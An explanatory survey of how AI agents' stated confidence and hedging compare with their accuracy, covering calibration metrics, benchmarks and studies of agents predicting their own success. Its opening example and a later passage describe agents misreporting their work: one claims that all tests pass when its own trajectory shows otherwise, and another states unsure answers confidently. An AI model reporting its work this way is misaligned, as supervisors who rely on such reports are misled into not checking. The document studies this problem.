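# Expressed confidence and hedging in AI agents compared with their actual accuracy

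## What does it mean for an agent's confidence to match its accuracy?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a code runner or a file editor. A person gives it a goal, such as repairing a program or booking a flight. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it returns an answer or finished work. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and everything the tools returned.

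Agents can take many steps to finish a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested five open-weight models (two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) on web-research questions with hard-to-find answers, and the average run on the English-language set took about 32 steps. A supervisor running several agents will not read every step, so they rely heavily on expressed confidence, which is anything in an agent's output or behaviour that tells a person how sure it is. Expressed confidence can match accuracy in two ways, and an agent can achieve either without the other. The agent can be right about as often as it indicates, and it can be surer of the work it gets right than of the work it gets wrong.

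### Numbers, hedges, stops and reports

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The agent reads the payment code and writes that it is 85% sure it can fix the fault. A few steps later, it writes that the second charge "probably" comes from a retry after a slow reply from the bank, and it rewrites the retry function. It then finds forty old orders with a double charge and stops to ask the developer whether to refund them. Finally, it reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass.

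The 85% is verbalized confidence, a probability or score that the model writes out. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. The stop is an escalation, because the agent hands a decision to a person instead of proceeding. An agent abstains when it simply declines to answer or act because it is unsure. The report doesn't mention certainty, but it still expresses high confidence, because a flat "all tests pass" gives the developer no reason to look. If the trajectory shows that the agent last ran the tests before its final edit, the report is an overclaim, which is a report of work or completion that the agent's own trajectory contradicts.

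Each of these signals has to be checked differently. Testing an "85%" takes many tasks, because an agent that succeeds 85% of the time still fails on the rest. A hedge has to be translated into a probability before anyone can test it the same way. When an agent stops, usually nobody finds out whether it would have gone wrong had it continued. The report is in one respect the easiest to check, because a person can compare a single report with a single trajectory and see whether the tests ran.

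### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so those probabilities are the obvious place to look for its internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, November 2026) takes the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs, rescales them to add up to one, and uses the largest as the model's confidence. The paper's other internal measure is agreement among repeated answers. The model is asked the same question ten times, and if seven of the answers match, its confidence is 0.7.

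Confidence is harder to measure in free-text answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so anyone counting how often answers agree must first group them by meaning. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by showing the model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and measuring the probability the model assigned to "true".

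Neither a model's token probabilities nor its written confidence score directly shows what it knows. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) treats token probabilities as an imperfect signal that is often miscalibrated itself, and tests only whether the written score moves with them. It mostly doesn't. Across 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the question-by-question correlation between the two averaged 0.135. This is partly because many models write a score near the top of the scale for nearly every question, so the score varies too little to track the probabilities.

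An agent's expressed confidence can be compared with its internal confidence or with its accuracy. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, call a match with internal confidence "faithful calibration"; calibration in the ordinary sense is a match with accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) similarly distinguishes faithful expression, which has to agree with the model's internal state, from a true answer, which has to agree with the outside world. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten and expresses certainty is entirely faithful, but someone deciding whether to accept its work needs its confidence to match its accuracy.

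The reader's confidence in the model's answer is a third quantity. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) illustrates this with an invented example. A model picks option C with an internal probability of 0.46 and writes an explanation. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95. The correct answer is A. The paper defines two gaps between model and reader. The calibration gap is how much worse the reader's confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's internal confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much worse the reader is than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

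This problem especially affects hedges, because readers don't take "probably" to mean one exact probability. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for a lower and an upper bound on how sure an AI model sounded. The average gap between the bounds ranged from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi, with English at 23. Scoring "probably" as exactly 0.7 hides that spread, and two readers of the same sentence may well act differently on it.

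The choice of confidence signal for an agent depends partly on which signals are available. As Oh, Park and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (February 2026), the companies behind most frontier models don't consistently release token probabilities, and repeating a long task ten times to measure agreement takes ten times as much computation. Having the agent write its confidence as a number takes almost no extra computation and works with any model. But no theory supports that number, so the only way to learn whether it is reliable is to compare it with results.

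### Measuring the match

Let $c$ be the confidence an agent states on a task, as a number between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency:

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the agent states.}$$

When confidence matches accuracy, about 80 of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

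A reliability diagram is the usual way to show how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. The analyst groups tasks into bins by stated confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of successes on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the agent succeeded less often than its stated confidence implied. Guo and colleagues warn that the basic diagram doesn't show how many tasks are in each bin. A point far below the diagonal may therefore represent three tasks or three hundred.

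Several single numbers summarise the same data. Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus the actual success rate, when the result is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \bar{c} - \bar{y}.$$

It is easy to read, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) stops them cancelling by taking the size of the gap in each bin before averaging. With $n$ tasks in $M$ bins, and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$,

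$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

An agent minimises its expected Brier score by stating the true probability rather than a higher or lower one. Stating 50% every time scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for uninformative answers.

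Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its level. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call it sensitivity, the term in research on human confidence. The standard measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the name is more forbidding than the idea. Pair every success with every failure and count how often the success got the higher confidence, with a tie worth half. With $n_S$ successes and $n_F$ failures,

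$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs where the success scored higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{ties})}{n_S \times n_F}.$$

Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some published formulas, including the one in Steyvers and colleagues, leave out the credit for ties. This omission matters for written percentages, which often tie because models tend to give round numbers, but not for token probabilities, which almost never tie.

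### Ten tasks, worked through

An agent attempts ten tasks. It reports 90% confidence on five and succeeds on three of them. It reports 60% confidence on the other five and succeeds on two.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, reporting 90% confidence on five and 60% on the other five, and succeeds on three of the first group and two of the second. Its mean confidence is 75% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the 90% group and 0.20 in the 60% group. Each group contains half the tasks, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.25. For the Brier score, each success at 90% contributes 0.01 and each failure 0.81, while each success at 60% contributes 0.16 and each failure 0.36. These sum to 3.05 over the ten tasks, giving a Brier score of 0.305.

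The AUROC compares each of the five successes with each of the five failures, which gives 25 pairs. The success had the higher confidence (90% against 60%) in nine pairs, the two were tied in twelve, and the failure had the higher confidence in four. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

A second agent that succeeds on the same five tasks but states 50% confidence every time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, both better than the first agent's. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50 and its stated confidence doesn't help identify the five failures. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a forecaster that always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which predictions are more likely to be correct.

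| What the agent states | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% in place of 90%, 40% in place of 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The last row shows the first agent after someone has replaced each confidence it stated with its actual success rate at that confidence. Calibration is now perfect, but discrimination hasn't changed, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. A supervisor with enough past results can correct wrong confidence levels this way. The correction can't add discrimination to the agent that always says 50%, and a supervisor needs discrimination to use confidence to choose which work to check.

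The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them. The first agent's score of 0.305 is 0.25 for the unpredictability of the tasks, plus 0.065 for miscalibration, minus 0.01 for discrimination. The agent's confidence carries some information about which tasks will fail, but this lowers its score much less than its overconfidence raises it.

The same split appears in real models. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict which questions it would answer correctly. After training on trivia alone, its predictions on arithmetic problems had a very good AUROC of 0.928 but a mediocre Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. The trivia-trained version already ranked the arithmetic problems well, but its probabilities were at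 the wrong level.

Ten tasks are far too few to judge an agent on. Five tasks can produce a success rate of 80% or 100% but never 90%, so even an agent whose "90%" was exactly right would show a gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE has the same problem, and it also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such choices can change which method scores best, so a difference of a point or two in ECE between two studies means little.

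Calibration also depends on both the agent and the tasks. The agent that always says 50% looks perfectly calibrated because it happened to succeed on half of its tasks. If it still said 50% on harder tasks, where it succeeded only 20% of the time, it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

### From one answer to a chain of actions

All of these measures were developed for single predictions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), "the probability that I know", which is the chance that it will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. They estimated the true value by sampling 30 answers per question and taking the share that were correct. Even for single predictions, this measure can give odd results. A model asked for any composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and be right about three times in four, so its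 P(IK) would be about 75% even though it was guessing.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), extended P(IK) to P(IS), "the probability that I succeed". They define it as the probability that an agent running on model $M$ succeeds at task $t$, given the information $\mathcal{I}$ available when someone asks:

$$P(\text{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}).$$

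The last term, $\mathcal{I}$, changes as the work proceeds. Before the work begins, it may be a bug report and the existing code; halfway through, it includes a partial trajectory; at the end, it includes a finished patch. In the opening example, the estimates at those points are 72%, 78% and 92%, but the patch fails. All three models tested, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, overestimated their success. A separate run of the same model gives the estimate, so P(IS) is a model's judgement of what an agent like itself will achieve, and the run that did the work may never have expressed that figure.

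It is also hard to work out how confident an agent should be in a whole task from its confidence in each step. If steps fail independently, their probabilities can be multiplied, so twenty steps at 95% each would have a 36% chance of all going right. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show how wrong the product can be when steps are not independent. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed exactly when the same fair coin lands heads. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on each, but the product is 25% and the true chance of finishing is 50%. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent is still perfectly calibrated on each step and the product is still 25%, but the agent never finishes.

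Real agents complicate this further because they can recover from mistakes. An agent may search again after a failed search and complete the task despite several bad steps, so multiplying step probabilities doesn't give its chance of success. It can also be unclear what a confidence figure stated partway through refers to. In one trajectory that Li and colleagues print, an agent looking for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador states 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% over its first four searches, then finds the man and rises to 95%. The early figures were about search directions it later dropped. For this reason, Lin and colleagues ask for calibration against the final outcome to be measured separately at each checkpoint. If an analyst pools the checkpoints, underconfidence early on can hide overconfidence later.

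Some of the uncertainty in an agent's task comes from outside the model. Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty of a trajectory as the sum of the uncertainty in the initial request and, at every step, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in the response from the user or tool. A vague instruction or an unreliable database adds to the total, and even a perfect measure of the model's confidence in its own actions would miss that addition.

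Every formula above takes the success label $y$ as given. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, but for a software patch, "success" generally means that certain tests pass, and a patch can pass them while breaking something they don't cover. Li and colleagues had a language model compare each agent's final answer with a reference answer. Labels for single steps are even scarcer, and whether a step worked may depend on what happens later. Mistakes in $y$ carry over into the results, so a lenient set of tests will make an overconfident agent look calibrated.

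The measures also count every failure the same, which is defensible for quiz questions because a reader can ignore a wrong answer. But an agent that has refunded the wrong forty customers has already moved the money, and an honest "40% sure" in its closing report comes too late to help. Lin and colleagues therefore separate the chance that a trajectory will fail from the intervention advantage, the expected gain from stepping in now instead of letting the agent continue. Two runs with the same chance of failure can have completely different intervention advantages. A booking agent that is 60% sure of the travel dates can raise that figure with one message to the customer, but if it has already bought a non-refundable ticket, asking no longer saves the fare.

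## Do percentages and hedging words track accuracy on single questions?

Researchers first studied written confidence on single questions, where an answer key shows whether the model was right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, introduced the idea of having a language model write out its confidence instead of computing it from token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, wrote a short prompt that researchers still use to request the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct.

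Early results conflicted. Tian and colleagues found written probabilities better calibrated than the probabilities they estimated by sampling, according to Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). Xiong, Hu and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) that agreement among repeated answers did better than written confidence. The models in those studies are long out of date, but people still argue over which kind of confidence to trust.

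### Percentages from recent models

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, with a public leaderboard that records stated confidence for dozens of models. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions. Each model gives a final answer and an estimate of its confidence, and another model compares the answer with the key. The leaderboard shows accuracy next to a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each confidence bin before averaging:

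$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left(\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right)^2}.$$

It works like ECE but gives more weight to large gaps. When the test first came out, every model that Scale Labs measured had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80 percentage points. By late 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 percentage points.

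A model can achieve most of that fall in error just by answering more questions correctly, without any gain in self-knowledge. Suppose a model writes "94%" next to every answer. Its error is 86 points if its accuracy is 8%, and falls to 39 points, the same as the leader's, if its accuracy rises to 54.8%.

Calibration can vary a lot between models with about the same accuracy. The next two models on the board are right on 46.5% and 46.4% of questions, but their RMS calibration errors are 20 and 51. RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the first model's confidence can't have averaged more than about 67%. It evidently gives lower percentages on hard questions, at least some of the time. Its error of 20 is the best on the board but still large for anyone reading the percentages literally.

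Scale Labs' choice of questions probably makes models look worse than they would on ordinary ones. A question reached human review only if several of the leading models of the time got it wrong, which favours questions that models answer confidently but incorrectly. The filter did not use newer models, so it should affect them less. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models look overconfident, because the key marks some confident right answers wrong. Scale Labs removed errors that outside reviewers had reported by March 2025, and the Center for AI Safety, its partner on the test, has kept cleaning a separate version since.

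Other tests record confidence more coarsely, by letting a model decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the testing company Artificial Analysis. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining costs nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore expects to gain

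$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

by answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. To score well, a model has to know which side of 50% it is on.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so. Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Fable 5.2's rounded scores imply a rate of about 57%. The lowest rate is 4%, shared by two versions of Google's Gemini 4 (Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort). Neither is among the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so each can be right on at most about two-thirds of the questions.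 They get fewer answers right than Fable 5.2 but also make far fewer mistakes.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that is correctly 60% sure on thirty questions should answer all thirty under this scoring, and it will get about twelve wrong. Those errors raise its hallucination rate even though its confidence was accurate. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, and the third-lowest rate on the board, 8%, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B.

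Before Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a net score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%. Those figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, twice the share for Fable 5.2. An easier test can't explain the improvement, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Most of the improvement seems to come from getting more questions right. Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about 73% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined the rest. At that same rate, Fable 5.2's higher accuracy would have reduced its share of wrong answers from 24% to about 15%. The remaining three points come from declining a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

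### The same answer under different measurements

Both sides of the old dispute over written confidence and token probabilities assume that each has a fixed value for a given answer. Kim and Kang tested that assumption on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B). Each model answered questions from four standard sets, using the 2023 prompt from Tian and colleagues, which gave twenty combinations of model and question set. Kim and Kang kept every answer, its written probability and its mark as right or wrong unchanged, and varied only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token probability.

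The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. The average score was 0.149 when computed after the bare question and 0.732 when computed after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

A likely reason is that a chat model, given a bare question, tends to begin with a whole sentence. It may therefore give "Paris" a low probability as its first word even when it is certain that Paris is the capital of France. Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. Most of the change in how the two kinds of confidence compared appeared once the prompt included a request for a short guess, even without a request for a probability.

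| Confidence in the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Written confidence showed much better discrimination than the token score after the bare question, but worse discrimination after the full prompt. The token score's ECE was almost identical in the two conditions, although its errors went in opposite directions. The score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the full prompt.

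The effect is larger within single combinations than in these averages. Changing the preceding text moved the difference in ECE between written and token confidence by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average difference itself, 0.304. Whether written or token confidence was the better signal changed in eight of the twenty combinations on ECE and in eight on AUROC, counting only changes that hold up given the statistical uncertainty. Changing how ECE was computed moved the difference by at most 0.027.

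The rule for marking answers can also affect the comparison between token scores and written probabilities. When Kim and Kang marked the same answers again and accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, measured accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Token scores after the bare question had mostly been too low, so the stricter marking brought accuracy closer to them and further from the written probabilities. Token confidence improved relative to written probabilities in all 15 combinations in this test.

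A claim that one kind of confidence is better calibrated than another therefore means little without the full prompt and the marking rule. Kim and Kang found that published studies use different prompts and that some don't report them. Their result doesn't show that any particular earlier conclusion was wrong. The models they tested were small and gave short answers without reasoning first, though the shift persisted in four larger models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters. The weak correlation that Zhang and colleagues found between written scores and token probabilities may partly reflect the same problem.

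Findings about written confidence alone are more reliable, because a written "90%" does not depend on how token probabilities are computed. Written confidence in these five models was badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.433, but it tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones (AUROC 0.702).

Stated confidence did much worse when the models had to judge answers that Kim and Kang supplied. On average, the reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two answers got the same number in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher one in 22%. The models could reject an obviously irrelevant answer, giving it an average confidence of 0.183. Spelling also affected their confidence. When a trivia question had several accepted forms of the answer, the standard form got 0.114 more confidence than the first listed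 alternative. Asking a model of this size to put a percentage on someone else's answer is a poor way to find mistakes.

### How often hedged answers are right

Hedges don't come with a number to compare with accuracy. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, got round this by ignoring what a phrase means to people and counting how often the model is right when it uses it. They call the result marker confidence:

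$$\text{marker confidence} = \frac{\text{correct answers that contain the phrase}}{\text{all answers that contain the phrase}}.$$

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 of them are right, the phrase has a marker confidence of 75% for that model on those questions. If the figure stays at 75% on new questions, readers can learn what the phrase means when that model uses it, so it doesn't matter much if they first took it to mean 90%.

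Liu, Zong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. The prompt required one confidence phrase in every answer. The researchers measured how often answers with each phrase were correct on one batch of questions, then used that rate to predict accuracy on another batch. The average calibration error was 8.17 percentage points when both batches came from the same set and 17.73 when they came from different sets. When the same models gave their confidence as percentages, the average error was 16.60 points.

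This comparison is biased towards hedges, which appear to beat percentages on familiar material and roughly match them elsewhere. The researchers used the model's actual results to convert each phrase into a probability, but took the percentages at face value. Percentages would also improve with the same correction. The within-set figure also leaves out discrimination, so a model could get an error near zero by writing "fairly certain" after every answer.

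The accuracy of answers given with the same phrase varied across question sets, with a standard deviation equal to 23% of the phrase's average accuracy. For a phrase that is right 70% of the time overall, that is about 16 percentage points. The variation was smallest for GPT-4o (16%) and largest for Qwen2.5-7B (31%). Much of it follows the difficulty of the questions, as a phrase's accuracy had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the same set. When the questions get harder, answers marked "fairly certain" are right less often, and the model doesn't switch to a weaker phrase often enough to make up for it.

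The order of the phrases by accuracy mostly did not hold from one question set to another, so a supervisor can't assume that "fairly certain" answers are right more often than "possibly" answers. The average rank correlation between question sets was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37. The average was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, so chance variation in rare phrases does not seem to explain the result. The order was also unstable within mathematics, where the rank correlation between school-level and competition-level questions was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B.

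The paper is too harsh in criticizing the models for almost never using a phrase with an accuracy below 10%. All the questions were yes/no or multiple choice, and a model that guesses blindly on a yes/no question is right half the time. To get below 10%, it would have to be systematically wrong.

### Whether a hedge matches internal confidence

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) started a line of work on faithful hedges, which compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. These studies have mostly found that the two match poorly, but they judge decisiveness by human standards. A model could consistently use "perhaps" for things it is quite sure of, and this would count as a mismatch.

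Liu and Cohan (May 2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this more lenient idea on 13 models from the GPT-5, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama families, using 11 question sets. They measured internal confidence for each sentence of an answer by having a language model judge how many of the repeated answers contradicted that sentence, with fewer contradictions meaning higher confidence. For each model and question set, the average over all sentences containing "I think" is the internal confidence that goes with that phrase.

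Within one question set, these averages were fairly stable. They differed from the models' internal confidence in new sentences by between 0.08 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.16 (Llama-3.1-8B). Across question sets, the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different phrases were also close together, even though the models' internal confidence in single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Larger models' averages varied less from one set to another, but they did not distinguish the phrases any better.

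The ranking of phrases held up better, but largely because Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own. With that category included, the rank correlation between question sets was 0.68 or more for most models, far above the 0.21 for marker confidence a year earlier. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Among the five models in the main comparison, only Qwen3-1.7B kept its ranking. The ranking therefore reliably supports only a rough distinction, that models tend to be more consistent in what they state flatly than in what they hedge. A supervisor can learn something from whether an agent hedged at all, but much less from whether it chose "likely" or "possibly".

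A faithful hedge can still mislead readers about accuracy. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "probably" opened in 1932 and gives the same year in seven of ten further attempts. "Probably" fairly describes the model's internal confidence, so the hedge is faithful. Now suppose the model answers a hundred questions about bridges this way, but only forty answers are right because it learned many of the dates from one inaccurate guidebook. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 70% is then overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though every hedge is faithful. Hedges can also be well calibrated but unfaithful. A model that repeats nearly all its answers every time might write "probably" because it was instructed to be modest. If seventy of its hundred answers are right, "probably" matches its accuracy but understates its internal confidence.

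Expressed confidence is loosely related to accuracy. In eight of the 13 models Liu and Cohan tested, the internal confidence behind a phrase had an average correlation of at least 0.6 with accuracy across question sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was only 0.07.

Recent models can fail to hedge when they should, which is more dangerous than hedging needlessly because it gives a supervisor no reason to check the answer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

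### Hedging from habit, and what it costs

People often hedge without being in doubt. "You may want to check that date" is a polite way to tell a colleague that the date is wrong. Language models learn from human writing, so some of their hedges may well be polite too, and such hedges carry no information about whether the answer is right. Comparing how often a phrase appears in right and wrong answers shows whether it is informative. If "I think" appears in 40% of each, it should not change a reader's confidence in the answer.

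Liu and Cohan found that the sentences whose wording least matched the model's internal confidence clustered around phrases that models use when they are fairly consistent. They suggest that models may use these phrases automatically, whatever their actual uncertainty, and that phrases for low confidence reflect more genuine doubt. They also tried a system prompt that told models they had good access to their own uncertainty. In all four models tested, the confidence levels that different phrases corresponded to moved closer together, and the spread for Llama-3.1-8B fell by more than half. Earlier work had found that this prompt brings hedges closer to what human readers expect, so a model can apparently sound more suitably uncertain while its phrases distinguish less between its own levels of confidence.

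Liu, Zong and colleagues noticed that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, produced far fewer confidence phrases than the instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that the habit of using these phrases comes partly from later training. But in both studies the researchers asked for hedges in the prompt, so the results can't show whether a hedge expresses doubt or politeness, or how often models hedge unprompted.

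Too much hedging makes hedges useless as warnings. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, of which ninety are right. If it hedges eight of the ten wrong answers and twelve of the right ones, a reader who checks every hedged answer makes 20 checks and finds eight mistakes. If it hedges all ten wrong answers and eighty of the right ones, the reader makes 90 checks to find ten. In the second case, a hedged answer has an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for an answer picked at random. The reader would probably start ignoring the hedges and miss all ten mistakes.

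Declining to answer has a bigger downside than hedging, because a reader can still use a hedged answer that turns out to be right. In September 2026 Anthropic compared how its models Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 answered factual questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy was slightly lower. If net accuracy means right answers minus wrong ones, a little less than half of the extra answers were right, so by declining more often, Mythos 5 withheld nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

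Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a mistake is. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{k}{k + 1}.$$

AA-Omniscience uses $k = 1$, which puts the threshold at 50%, and Mythos 5's extra caution there made almost no difference to the total. With $k = 9$, the threshold is 90%, so a model should decline many questions that it would probably get right.

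## Can an agent tell whether it will finish a task correctly?

An agent has to judge a whole chain of actions, sometimes before it has taken most of them, while a model answering a question from memory has only one answer to judge. The agent's work may also face tests that it never sees. Two studies from 2026 measured how well agents predict their own success. Both found that agents expect to succeed far more often than they do, but their results differ on whether an agent that reports high confidence at the end of a run is any more likely to have succeeded.

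### Estimates before, during and after a software repair

In a February 2026 study, Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that on average change 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate run of the same model acted as a reviewer. The reviewer could read files and search the project's history but could not run code. It estimated the chance of success before the work began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and after the code changes were finished.

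| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
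| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a reviewer would get by estimating 50% for every patch. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%.

The reviewers barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. The AUROC values are also imprecise because there were so few successes to compare. The 95% intervals for the finished patch, 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5, both include 0.5, which is chance level.

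The estimates made before any work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made with the patch in view. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and less attentive to the task's difficulty. In one task, which added a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser, the reviewer's early estimate was 45%, on the grounds that an agent might not find the exact name of a setting in another program. The estimate rose to 82% when the reviewer was shown a tidy patch, but the patch failed. This example fits the explanation, but the overall pattern is weak. None of the differences is statistically significant, and if there were no real difference, the results for three models would still all go in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

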